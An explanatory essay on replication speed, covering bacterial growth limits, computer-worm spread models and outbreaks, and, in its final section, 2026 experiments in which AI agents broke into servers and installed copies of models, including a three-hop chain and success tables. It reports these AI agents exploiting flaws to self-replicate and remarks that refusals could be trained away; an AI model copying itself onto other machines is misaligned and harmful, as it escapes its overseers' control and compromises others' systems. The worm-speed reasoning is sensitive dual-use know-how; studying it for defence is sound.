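The usual explanation for why larger bodies take longer to build is that they take in less energy for their size. Energy intake rises roughly with M^(3/4), while the material needed for a new body rises with M, so the time to build one rises with M/M^(3/4), or M^(1/4). For machines, the expected exponent is closer to 1/3, because an arm half as long has half as far to move and can move just as fast.

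The data are rougher than the formula suggests. "Replication time" means the time between cell divisions for bacteria, gestation for mammals and the time to first flowering for trees. Gestation leaves out the years a young animal needs to mature, so large mammals appear to replicate faster than they do. The pattern can also reverse within a species. The fastest-growing *E. coli* cells are also the largest, since they need the most ribosomes.

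Replication speed also depends on how much of itself a replicator has to build. One robot that assembles copies of itself from a few ready-made LEGO parts replicates much faster than expected for its mass. An AI system that installs itself on an existing computer has even less to build, because somebody else has built all the hardware.

### From one cell to the mass of the Earth

Suppose a single bacterium of 10^-15 kg kept doubling every 20 minutes. The Earth weighs 6 × 10^24 kg, or 6 × 10^39 times as much. Since 2^132 is about 5.4 × 10^39, the descendants would match the Earth's mass after about 132 doublings, which would take 44 hours, or 22 hours for *V. natriegens* at its top speed.

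In a laboratory flask, oxygen often runs short first. Brückner and colleagues report that a gram (dry weight) of *V. natriegens* uses about 28 millimoles of oxygen per hour. A litre of water in contact with air holds about a quarter of a millimole, which a gram of cells would use up in half a minute. Engineers can stir harder and pump in more oxygen, and with a steady supply of glucose they have grown cultures of up to 60 grams per litre. If each cell has a dry weight of 0.3 picograms, typical of *E. coli*, that is 2 × 10^14 cells per litre. A single cell would reach that number in about 48 doublings, leaving 84 to go.

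Bacteria in a larger container would still run short of nutrients, only later. About 15% of a bacterium's mass is carbon. Based on Freitas's estimate of the carbon in all living things, the bacteria would need all of that carbon after about 103 doublings, or 34 hours. Their mass would then be less than two billionths of the Earth's.

Waste builds up as bacteria use up their food. *E. coli* growing quickly on sugar releases acetic acid even when it has oxygen, and the acid eventually slows its growth.

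Outside the laboratory, other microbes have usually taken the food already. *Microbes in nature are limited by carbon and energy* (Hobbie and Hobbie, 2013) describes starvation as the normal state of most microbes. A gram of soil holds about a billion bacteria, many of them barely active but ready to absorb any food that appears. When researchers added sugars and amino acids to liquid extracted from grassland soil, up to 90% disappeared within 15 minutes. A newcomer would have to compete with these cells for food, and some of them release toxins.

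Viruses and predators then kill many of the cells that do grow. *Biological, genomic, and biogeographic characterization of two lytic phages infecting Vibrio natriegens* describes two viruses that attack even the fastest-growing species. One infected bacterium can release a hundred or more new viruses, often within half an hour. Amoebae and other single-celled predators eat bacteria whole. Viruses and predators both multiply when bacteria are plentiful, so the loss rate rises as the bacterial population grows.

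The total effect of these losses is easiest to see in open water. Hobbie and Hobbie put the average growth rate of bacteria drifting in lakes, estuaries and oceans at about 0.2 per day. At that rate, a population without losses would grow a thousandfold in five weeks. But the density of these bacteria stays close to a million cells per millilitre, so losses must remove about a fifth of the population every day.

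### Growth limited to an edge

Geometry alone would prevent bacteria from reaching the Earth's mass by doubling every 20 minutes. A ball of bacteria with that mass and the density of water would have a radius of about 11,000 km. During the last doubling, its surface would have to move outwards at nearly two kilometres per second.

A bacterial colony on a plate of nutrient jelly grows more slowly relative to its size as it gets larger. Cells near the rim use up the food before it reaches the interior, where cells starve and stop dividing. If only a band of width w keeps growing, at rate r, the rim advances at about rw, regardless of the colony's size. Suppose the band is 50 micrometres wide and its cells double every 20 minutes. The radius then grows by about 0.1 millimetres per hour. A colony with a radius of one millimetre takes about four hours to double its area, and one with a radius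 of ten millimetres takes about 40, even though the cells at the rim divide at the same rate in both.

When individuals also move about at random, the front travels at a speed that the biologist R. A. Fisher worked out in 1937:

v = 2√(rD)

The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly random movement spreads the population out. Far ahead of the front, individuals are so sparse that they still multiply exponentially, at rate r. If their density falls off with distance x as e^(−kx), growth and movement together advance the front at speed r/k + Dk. The lowest possible speed is 2√(rD), and a population that starts in one place settles at that speed.

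For swimming bacteria, the diffusion coefficient D might be 200 square micrometres per second. With a 20-minute doubling time, they would advance 2.4 millimetres per hour and take nearly 50 years to travel a kilometre. Halving the doubling time would raise the speed by only 41%, because speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate r.

People released muskrats, a North American rodent, near Prague in 1905. The ecologist David Andow and colleagues (1990) estimated the muskrats' growth rate r at 0.2 to 1.1 per year and their diffusion coefficient D at 51 to 230 square kilometres per year. With these values, the formula predicts that the front moves 6.4 to 31.8 kilometres per year. The observed speeds were 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres per year, so the formula gets the scale about right, but some fronts moved far more slowly than it predicts. The formula can also underestimate the speed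 when organisms make long jumps. For example, a bacterium that travels by plane inside a passenger can start a new colony thousands of kilometres ahead of the front.

### Doubling times in the wild

Nobody can watch *E. coli* divide inside a healthy gut, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, used mutations as a clock. Bacteria collected in different years show how quickly a species accumulates mutations. Laboratory experiments show how many arise per generation. For *E. coli*, the figures are 1.44 × 10^-7 per DNA letter per year and 2.54 × 10^-10 per letter per generation. Dividing one by the other gives about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours. They had both figures for five species:

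| Species | Doubling time in the laboratory | Estimate in the wild (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 20 minutes | 15 ± 7.7 hours |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 ± 7.9 hours |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 ± 0.8 hours |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 ± 1.0 hours |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 ± 0.3 hours |

The median doubling time of bacteria in general, inferred from mutation data on multiple species, is about seven hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 14.2 hours.

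The method assumes that mutations arise at the same rate per generation in the wild as in the laboratory. Stress probably makes them more frequent in the wild, in which case the true doubling times are longer than estimated. But natural selection removes some harmful mutations before anyone can count them, which Gibson and colleagues think makes their estimates about 37% too long. Other researchers independently estimated from the ribosome content of *P. aeruginosa* in a cystic fibrosis patient that it doubled every 1.9 to 2.4 hours, close to the 2.3 hours in the table.

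These estimates measure how often cells divide, averaged over active and idle periods (b in the growth equation). Because the method ignores deaths, they don't measure how fast the population grows (b − d). For example, *E. coli* cells in the gut can divide every 15 hours on average for years while their population stays the same size.

In soil, the choice of method matters more. Hobbie and Hobbie cite generation times of 120 to 180 days calculated from the carbon dioxide that undisturbed soil gives off. Methods that add labelled nutrients and track their uptake mostly give 2 to 13 days. Hobbie and Hobbie distrust experiments that add food, because starving microbes absorb it at once and the result is a poor guide to how they normally live. Digging up a sample causes a similar problem, because cut roots and fungal threads leak sugars and amino acids.

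*Hydrogen stable isotope probing of lipids demonstrates slow rates of microbial growth* (Caro, McFarlin and colleagues, 2023) reports growth rates in three soils, measured without adding food. The researchers added water containing a little heavy hydrogen and measured over seven days how much of the hydrogen ended up in cell membranes, which cells build mainly when they grow. Average generation times were 14 days in a conifer forest soil, 19 in grassland and 45 in alpine tundra. Estimates from individual membrane fats, which come from different groups of microbes, ranged from 4 to 402 days. The tundra soil had the slowest growth but about 19 times as much living material as either of the others, so a large population does not imply fast growth.

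Even these times are probably too short, because Caro and colleagues mixed and watered the soil and kept it at 20°C, while the tundra site averages −3°C over the year. *Soil fungi remain active and invest in storage compounds during drought* reports a turnover time of 96 days for the microbes in another soil, rising to 184 to 204 days in a drought.

Growth is slower still under the seabed, where the only food is what sank and was buried long ago. No experiment could last long enough to time these cells, so Braun, Mhatre and colleagues (2017), in *Microbial turnover times in the deep seabed*, estimated their turnover from amino acids in the sediment. Cells build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, which slowly turn into an even mix of left- and right-handed forms after the cell dies. Sediments up to ten million years old contained fewer right-handed forms than their age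 would predict, so living microbes must be continually breaking down the remains and making new amino acids. From the size of this shortfall, Braun and colleagues calculated that most populations replace their cells every few years to few decades, with a maximum of about 120 years.

For some sites, these times are up to a hundred times shorter than earlier estimates from the same kind of model. Most of the change came from a faster rate for the chemical clock and a lower figure for carbon per cell, so the estimates could shift again. Growth underground isn't always this slow. *D:L-Amino Acid Modeling Reveals Fast Microbial Turnover of Days to Months* applies the method to warm sediment around hydrothermal vents in the Guaymas Basin and finds turnover within months. *Microbial growth rates captured using Raman SIP reveal a highly active subsurface* (2026) reports generation times from days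 to years in water from 250 to 270 metres down in Omani rock, where reactions between rock and water supply energy.

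## Computer worms: predicted top speeds and recorded outbreaks

A computer worm doesn't need to build hardware, because its host supplies it. To copy itself, the worm sends a few hundred or a few thousand bytes to another machine and gets that machine to run them, which usually takes no more than a second or so. It spends most of its doubling time finding machines with a flaw it can exploit, and the simplest way to find them is to try addresses at random.

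### The random-scanning model

Under IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, an address is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose V of these addresses lead to machines with the flaw that a worm exploits, and each infected machine probes s random addresses per second. A probe has a V/2^32 chance of reaching a vulnerable machine, so at the start each infected machine infects others at the rate

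r = sV/2^32

per second. Later, many probes reach machines that already have the worm. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, only a fraction 1 − a of the hits produce a new infection, and

da/dt = ra(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation again, with V as the ceiling. Its solution is

a = e^(r(t − T)) / (1 + e^(r(t − T)))

where T is the time at which the worm has reached half of the vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues tested the model on a simulated worm that sent 10 probes per second in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. The formula gives r = 2.5 per hour, and the simulated curve fitted 2.6.

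A worm finishes sooner when more machines are vulnerable. Starting from one machine, it takes about (ln V)/r to infect half of V vulnerable machines. The growth rate r rises in proportion to V, while ln V hardly changes. At 10 probes per second, a worm needs about five hours to infect half of 300,000 vulnerable machines but 41 hours to infect half of 30,000.

The model also assumes that copies search independently, but copies of the first version of Code Red did not. This version appeared about a week before the outbreak of 19 July 2001. Because of a bug, its random-number generator started from the same value on every machine, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly retried addresses that earlier ones had already tried, so infections grew only linearly and the worm never compromised many machines. The version that caused the outbreak was almost the same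 program with this bug fixed.

### Code Red and the cost of waiting

In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) counted 359,104 computers infected in about 13 hours. They monitored a block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses, along with two smaller networks, and looked for machines that tried to contact addresses where no computer existed. The number of infected machines grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, and at its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines per minute.

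In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted a growth rate of 1.6 per hour to the same kind of data, close to the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues found at another site. The logistic curve is steepest at the halfway point, where it adds rV/4 machines per unit of time. For r = 1.6 per hour and V = 360,000, that is 2,400 machines per minute, so the model also roughly matches the recorded peak.

Code Red ran 99 search tasks at once on each server. Each task requested a connection to a random address and waited for a reply. Most addresses never answered, so the task was idle until it gave up. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* puts each server's overall speed at about six addresses per second, so each task spent about 16 seconds per address. At six probes per second with 360,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives r = 1.8 per hour, as observed.

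Another measurement fits less well. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed roughly 11 probes per second from each infected machine, which would give a growth rate of 3.3 per hour. Repeated requests to addresses that hadn't answered, which add traffic without finding new targets, may explain part of the difference.

Researchers call a worm like this latency-limited, because waiting for replies limits its speed. A faster connection would hardly have sped up Code Red. A connection request takes about 40 bytes, so six per second come to about 2 kilobits per second, a small fraction of what a dial-up modem could carry. Running more tasks in parallel helps up to a point, but each one uses memory, and the computer loses time switching between them.

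The formula for r doesn't apply to two other worms from 2001, Code Red II and Nimda, because their targets weren't uniformly random. Code Red II, which was unrelated to Code Red, sent only an eighth of its probes to random addresses across the whole internet. It sent half to addresses in the same block of 16.8 million as its host, and three-eighths to addresses in the same block of 65,536. This probably helped it spread, because vulnerable machines tend to cluster and because a worm that gets past an organisation's firewall can then infect the machines behind it. Nimda spread in at least five ways, including email and infected web pages. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, its probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second in half an hour.

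### The predictions of 2002

To see how much faster a worm could spread, Staniford and colleagues first simulated one that sent 100 probes per second instead of 10, again with 300,000 vulnerable machines. This raises r to 25 per hour, so the number of infected machines doubles about every 100 seconds. The formula gives 52 minutes to infect 99.99% of the machines, and the simulated worm also took a little under an hour.

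Most of this time is spent at the beginning and end of the outbreak. Infecting the first 10,000 machines takes about 22 minutes, but a worm that starts with a list of that many targets can skip almost all of this stage. Going from half of the machines to 99.99% takes another 22 minutes, because by then most of the vulnerable machines that random probes reach are already infected. The worm's copies could avoid this waste by dividing the addresses among themselves. At 100 probes per second each, 300,000 machines could try every IPv4 address once in less than two and a half minutes. In the simulation, a worm with both improvements finished in about 15 minutes. Staniford and colleagues called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone being famous for 15 minutes.

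Staniford and colleagues also considered a "flash worm", which would start with a list of nearly all its targets and so would not need to search for them. If each copy infected ten others, seven generations would be enough to reach 3 million vulnerable servers. A home connection of the time could send ten copies of a 5-kilobyte worm in about three seconds, even at half capacity. Seven generations would therefore take about 21 seconds, and the researchers put the limit at under 30.

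Payload size matters much more when a worm doesn't have to search for targets. A 50-kilobyte worm would take ten times as long per generation as a 5-kilobyte worm on the same connection, and the weights of an AI model are at least hundreds of thousands of times larger than 5 kilobytes.

### Slammer removes the wait

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which the company had released a patch the previous July. The worm could exploit the flaw by sending a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data, without needing a reply. The entire worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, so every probe was also a complete copy. Code Red, by comparison, was about 4,000 bytes.

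An infected server sent these packets in a loop as fast as its connection allowed, so Slammer was bandwidth-limited. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported that one machine sent 26,000 packets per second and estimated an average of 4,000 per machine during the early growth. That average is almost 700 times Code Red's rate. Slammer had far fewer vulnerable machines to find, though, so its population grew only about 250 times as fast.

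The worm's total output passed 55 million probes per second after about three minutes. Within ten minutes, it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Many sites were blocking its packets within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine it could reach.

### Six seconds, not eight and a half

Nearly every account of Slammer gives its doubling time as 8.5 seconds. The figure comes from an early analysis by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. They estimated that each infected machine initially infected about seven others per minute, and treated this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds.

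But at seven infections per minute, each copy infects a new machine every 8.6 seconds, and new copies start infecting others immediately. In the continuous model, the population grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 8.6 seconds, so it doubles every 8.6 × ln 2, or about 5.9, seconds.

Two other sources support this reading. A graph in the printed version of *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives the fitted growth rate as 6.7 per minute, which means doubling every 6.2 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) gives 8.5 seconds as the "time constant" (e-folding time) of Slammer's exponential growth.

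Code Red's widely quoted doubling time of 37 minutes also appears to be an e-folding time mislabeled as a doubling time. At a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, the e-folding time is 37.5 minutes and the doubling time is 26 minutes. The published figures for both worms are too long by the same factor, so comparisons between them still hold.

The average probe rate fits the correction less well. With 4,000 probes per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives only 4.2 infections per minute, or a doubling time of ten seconds. Reaching seven per minute would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines or a higher average probe rate than estimated. Either is possible, because 75,000 is a lower bound and the probe rate is approximate. The fitted rate is better evidence because it comes directly from the growth curve. The worm needed only about 17 doublings, so the correction shortens the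 calculated length of the outbreak by less than a minute.

### How Slammer choked its own growth

The logistic model matches Slammer's recorded growth for roughly the first 40 seconds. After that, the number of probes levelled off abruptly, long before the worm ran out of machines to infect.

The cause was that infected servers shared connections. At 4,000 packets per second, one server sends about 13 megabits per second. A site with a 10-megabit connection could send out only about 2,800 of these packets per second, so a second infected server there added nothing to the spread outside the site. In the model, s therefore fell as the number of infected machines rose. If 75,000 machines had all continued at 4,000 packets per second, they would have sent 300 million per second, more than five times the 55 million that Moore and colleagues estimated.

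Once the total number of probes per second stops rising, the growth is no longer exponential. If all copies together send S probes per second, the number of new infections per second is

S × V(1 − a)/2^32

which no longer increases with the number of copies. Freitas's nanomachines behave similarly when they reach the heat limit, since the whole population then shares a fixed capacity. But the worm had so few machines left to find that this slowed it by minutes, not months. At 55 million probes per second, the uninfected share falls by a factor of e every 78 seconds, so the worm would find 90% of the remaining machines in three minutes.

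Without congestion, a worm would take about two minutes to spread from one machine to 90% of 100,000 if each infected machine initially infected seven others per minute. Congestion therefore delayed Slammer by between a few minutes and eight minutes. It greatly slowed the worm's growth but barely changed how many machines were eventually infected.

Moore and colleagues inferred the figure of 90% within ten minutes, because nobody could count the infections as they happened. They monitored only about one in 16,000 internet addresses. Slammer's random-number generator was also faulty, so each copy cycled through only part of the address space and many copies never probed a monitored address. Because different copies started at different points, together they still covered the whole address space, unlike copies of the first Code Red. The researchers estimated the total probe rate from their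 samples and calculated how much of the internet the worm must have covered. Their most accurate record ended after two minutes and 40 seconds.

They identified 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered the true number to be higher.

### What Slammer did and didn't saturate

Within minutes, Slammer saturated the connections of many sites and infected most of the machines with one particular flaw. People sometimes say it saturated the whole internet, but the infected addresses that Moore and colleagues identified make up about one in 57,000 of all IPv4 addresses.

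Most of the large backbone networks that carry traffic between providers remained stable, despite several reports of disruption. Weaver and colleagues noted that several of their monitoring points kept receiving the worm's packets at the full rate, which wouldn't have happened if the backbones had filled up. The worst congestion was at the edges of the network, where a few infected servers could fill their own organisation's connection and cut off every other computer there. Some routers and switches also crashed under the load.

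The worm contained no code meant to do damage, but the overload it caused disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. It also led airlines to cancel flights. Because of these disruptions, people remember the outbreak as larger than it was.

### Worms that start with a full target list

Staniford and colleagues revisited their 30-second flash-worm estimate in 2004 because of data from Slammer, and concluded that it was far too high. In their new simulations, a single-packet worm with a list of one million vulnerable machines infected 95% of them in 0.51 seconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. A worm that first had to set up a connection with each target took 1.3 and 3.3 seconds to reach the same percentages.

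The new estimate is faster mainly because it assumes very fast connections instead of home ones, and two generations instead of seven. The first machine contacts several thousand well-connected machines, and each of these contacts about a hundred more. Sending the first set of packets takes about 0.08 seconds, and the second about 0.04. The packets also cross the internet twice, taking an average of 0.1 seconds each time. Travel time therefore makes up most of the total, and even unlimited bandwidth would save only about 0.12 seconds. The simulated time is longer than the sum of these averages because some routes are much slower than others.

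Such a worm would also avoid Slammer's congestion, because it would send only about one packet per victim, or roughly 0.4 gigabytes in total for a million machines. Slammer sent more than 20 gigabytes every second at its peak, nearly all of it to addresses with nothing to infect.

These are simulations of a worm that nobody had seen in the wild by 2004. *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) points out that the half-second result depends on finding and using machines with a lot of spare bandwidth, starting with one on a 750-megabit connection. Such a connection was exceptional then but is much less so now.

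The target list is the harder part. It goes out of date as people patch, replace and disconnect machines, and one bad entry near the start cuts off every target that depended on it. If a share σ of the entries is wrong, the worm reaches a machine i steps from the start with probability (1 − σ)^i. With a fifth of the entries wrong, a two-step plan misses about 36% of the list, including the wrong entries themselves. With the same error rate, if each copy infects only two others, most targets are 18 or 19 steps away, and the worm reaches fewer than one in 50 of those. Plans in which each copy infects many others are therefore faster and more reliable, but they need a few machines with very good connections.

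### Witty and the question of a starting list

The Witty worm of March 2004 comes closest to a real example of a target list. It exploited a flaw in security products from Internet Security Systems a day after the company and the flaw's discoverers announced it. Like Slammer, it was bandwidth-limited and fitted into a single packet. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines and reached its peak in about 45 minutes.

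Most infected machines sent fewer than 60 packets per second over ordinary broadband connections, but the average was 357, rising to 970 at the height of the outbreak. Of these figures, only the average affects how fast a randomly scanning worm spreads. At 970 packets per second with 12,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of a little over four minutes. Starting from the 160 machines that Shannon and Moore observed after half a minute, the worm would reach 90% of its targets in 40 minutes, close to the observed time.

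Witty also confirmed the Slammer researchers' warning that a bandwidth-limited worm could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, so using unpopular software was no longer much protection. At Code Red's six probes per second, a worm with 12,000 vulnerable machines would have doubled only about every 11 hours.

The first 30 seconds don't fit the model. Shannon and Moore observed 110 infected machines within ten seconds, and calculated that a single copy had less than a one in 10^607 chance of finding that many at random in that time. They concluded that the worm's author had either started with a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled these 110.

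Errata Security (2014) offers a different explanation. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all traffic to a block of addresses. A sensor monitoring 16 million addresses is 16 million times more likely to receive a random probe than a computer with one address. According to Errata Security, 90% of the sensors monitoring 65,536 addresses each would have been infected within 1.2 seconds, and 90% of those monitoring 256 addresses each would have been infected within 97 seconds. The recorded curve would be the sum of two S-curves, a very fast one for the sensors and a slower one for ordinary machines.

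Witty's packets also contained evidence of which computers had infected which. The worm padded each packet with whatever was in the computer's memory, and later copies inherited some of this padding. Errata Security found two versions of the padding, but there should have been about a hundred if the worm's author had started with a list of a hundred machines.

This makes the second explanation more convincing. The figure of one in 10^607 assumes that each machine can receive probes at only one address, but the sensors could receive them at more than one. V in the formula should therefore be the number of addresses that lead to a vulnerable machine, not the number of vulnerable machines. Witty is poor evidence that anyone has used a target list, but it shows that random scanning can be much faster than one would expect from the number of machines.

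### Mirai and WannaCry

The best-known later outbreaks spread more slowly than Slammer or Witty. Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers by trying common default passwords. It doubled about every 76 minutes in its early hours. After 20 hours it had infected nearly 65,000 devices, which is about 16 doublings, so it kept up this pace for most of the first day. The number of infected devices then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 for a time. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports a later peak of 600,000.

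This spread was inefficient. By the random-scanning formula, a worm with 300,000 vulnerable devices to infect can double every 76 minutes if each infected device makes only about two effective probes per second. Guessing passwords probably accounts for much of the delay, because it takes several exchanges with each target, while Slammer needed one packet.

WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded payment, spread in May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing. According to the security company Armis, each infected machine ran 32 working tasks that tried random internet addresses, and each attempt took about 1.5 seconds. Each machine therefore made about 21 attempts per second, a few times Code Red's rate. WannaCry's speed was limited by latency, the time spent waiting for replies, which Slammer had avoided in 2003.

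WannaCry could spread faster inside an organisation, because a separate task tried addresses on the local network. At 1.5 seconds per attempt, this task could check a typical small network of 254 addresses in a little over six minutes. On a test network of 50 machines, the worm infected up to 16 within 100 seconds.

WannaCry's growth across the internet is harder to measure. Rapid7 (2017) ran decoy computers and recorded a surge of attacks from 12 to 14 May, most of them attempts to use the flaw that WannaCry exploited. But other programs also constantly probe the same file-sharing port, and a kill switch interrupted the outbreak. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), each copy also stopped scanning after 24 hours until somebody restarted the machine. Adaptive Security, citing *Fortune* magazine, gives a total of more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries.

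If 200,000 vulnerable machines had been reachable from the internet, the formula would give a doubling time of about 12 minutes. The actual number is uncertain because many victims were inside company networks.

The formula can also estimate the number of infected machines from the rate of attacks. Armis observed an average of 2.56 attacks per hour in its own monitoring. If this was the rate at each exposed address, about 140,000 infected machines must have been scanning the internet at the time.

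| Worm | Machines infected | Probes per second per machine | Early doubling time | Main limit on search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | about 6 | 23 to 26 minutes | waiting for replies |
| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | about 4,000 | about 6 seconds | bandwidth |
| Witty, 2004 | up to 12,000 | 357, rising to 970 | about 4 minutes (calculated) | bandwidth |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | about 2 (inferred) | 76 minutes | probably password guessing |
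| WannaCry, 2017 | more than 200,000 | about 21 | no reliable measurement | waiting for replies |

### Why fast worms became rare

The most likely reason is that attackers gain little from extreme speed. Slammer was detectable within minutes because it filled the connections it depended on, and its author got no obvious benefit. Shannon and Moore argued in 2004 that botnets, networks of hijacked machines under remote control, were a more serious threat than worms. A botnet can exploit the same flaws much more quietly, and its operators can give it new tasks later. The operators of the Mirai botnet used its hijacked devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. They needed many devices that stayed infected, and it hardly mattered whether collecting them took ten minutes or two days.

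Staniford and colleagues described an even quieter method in 2002. A "contagion" worm would spread only over connections people made anyway, when they visited an infected website or exchanged files, so it would produce almost no unusual traffic. The team estimated that such a worm could arguably have reached 10 million machines in the file-sharing networks of the time.

Suitable flaws are also scarce. Slammer and Witty both needed one that a single packet could exploit without any reply, in software that accepted packets from unknown senders. Moore and colleagues warned that such a flaw was not strictly required. A worm that needs replies can send connection requests at full speed and handle the answers separately as they arrive, though this takes more work to program. WannaCry evidently didn't use this technique, and it still caused a worldwide crisis.

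Fewer machines are probably exposed to each flaw as well. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, and home routers usually block connections that a computer inside hasn't requested. Both reduce V, which slows a random-scanning worm and limits how many machines it can infect. It is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to this and how much to attackers' preference for staying hidden, because either could explain the absence of outbreaks.

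Random scanning is too slow to spread a worm under IPv6, the newer addressing system. A standard IPv6 network has 2^64 addresses, even if it serves a single home or office. If 100,000 vulnerable machines shared one such network and each sent 4,000 probes per second once infected, the number of infected machines would take about 1,000 years to double. The worm would have to find targets another way, such as by using addresses stored on the machines it had infected. The Morris worm did this in 1988, when computers were so sparse among the available addresses that random guesses would rarely have found one.

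## Experiments in which AI models copied themselves to new machines

An ordinary worm can exploit only the flaws its author chose, but an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, can study an unfamiliar machine and work out its own way in. This gives it more possible hosts, but working out each attack takes time. In tests from 2024 and 2025, researchers gave models access to the target machine from the start, and one Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments published in 2026 by Palisade, Anthropic and a team led from the University of Toronto, the models usually had to get into the machines themselves.

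### Palisade's success rates

Air and colleagues at Palisade told an agent to take control of a named server, which ran a web application with one deliberate flaw, and install a working AI model on it. In most runs, both the agent's machine and its target were containers, walled-off environments that behave like separate computers. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

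The researchers tested several Qwen models, which are made by the Chinese company Alibaba and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The number at the end of a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that make up its weights.

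| Model | What it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
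| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

The rates that exclude refusals are more relevant to a worm that somebody builds on purpose, because its builder could retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. They are also rough estimates. With only 36 attempts, Opus 4.6's true success rate on this target could plausibly be from 65% to 90%.

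Most of these models took control of a server more often than they produced a working copy. Opus 4 took full control in all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 and produced none. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, took control in 35 of 36, so the increase in the success rate from 6% to 81% came entirely from moving the weights and getting them to run. Opus 4 moved the weights in only eight attempts. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32, but only six of those copies answered requests.

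The Qwen models failed at different stages. Qwen3.6-27B failed to gain control of the target in 20 of its 48 attempts, and in 11 others it moved the weights but couldn't start the copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained control 30 times, but in half of those runs it didn't launch the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Air and colleagues say late failures typically happened because transfers timed out or agents ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. They hadn't tuned the models or the surrounding software for this task, so a determined developer could probably get higher success rates from the same models on the same targets.

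### Three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes

A hop is one step in which an AI copy sets up a working copy on another machine. To test whether copies could make further copies, the Palisade team rented four machines with suitable chips, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different security flaw on each one outside Canada. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt, and the new copy did the same to the machine in Finland. The copy in Finland then installed another in India, and the researchers stopped the experiment. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

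In this chain, each copy made only one successor, so the number of copies rose by one every 54 minutes. If every copy had kept making more and never failed, the population would have doubled in that time. With failures, growth is slower. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and a share q of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1 + q per attempt, and the doubling time in minutes is

54 × ln 2 / ln(1 + q)

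The formula gives 63 minutes at Opus 4.6's 81% success rate and 2 hours 10 minutes at Qwen3.6-27B's 33%. It assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, but they may be shorter or longer, since an agent can give up early or keep trying for hours.

The chain shows that three hops in a row are possible, but not that they are likely. If each hop had a one-in-three chance of success, about one chain in 27 would get that far. The team also ran a more systematic test with Qwen3.5-122B, saving the state of successful copies and starting many new attempts from each saved state. The success rate was 19% on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, excluding refusals.

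It isn't clear whether the copies were getting worse. They took control of their targets more often than the original had, in 94% and 96% of attempts compared with 64%, but their targets had different flaws, which may have been easier to exploit. Most failures came later, in copying and starting the model. If the success rate does fall as a population spreads, the doubling time will lengthen with each generation. At a success rate of 6% per attempt, it would be about ten hours.

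### The simulator's 13,000 copies

Palisade also built a public simulator in which users can set the number of targets, network speed, success rate and length of time. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that with unlimited targets, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. This growth is slower than that of Code Red, which doubled in less than half an hour, but faster than that of Mirai.

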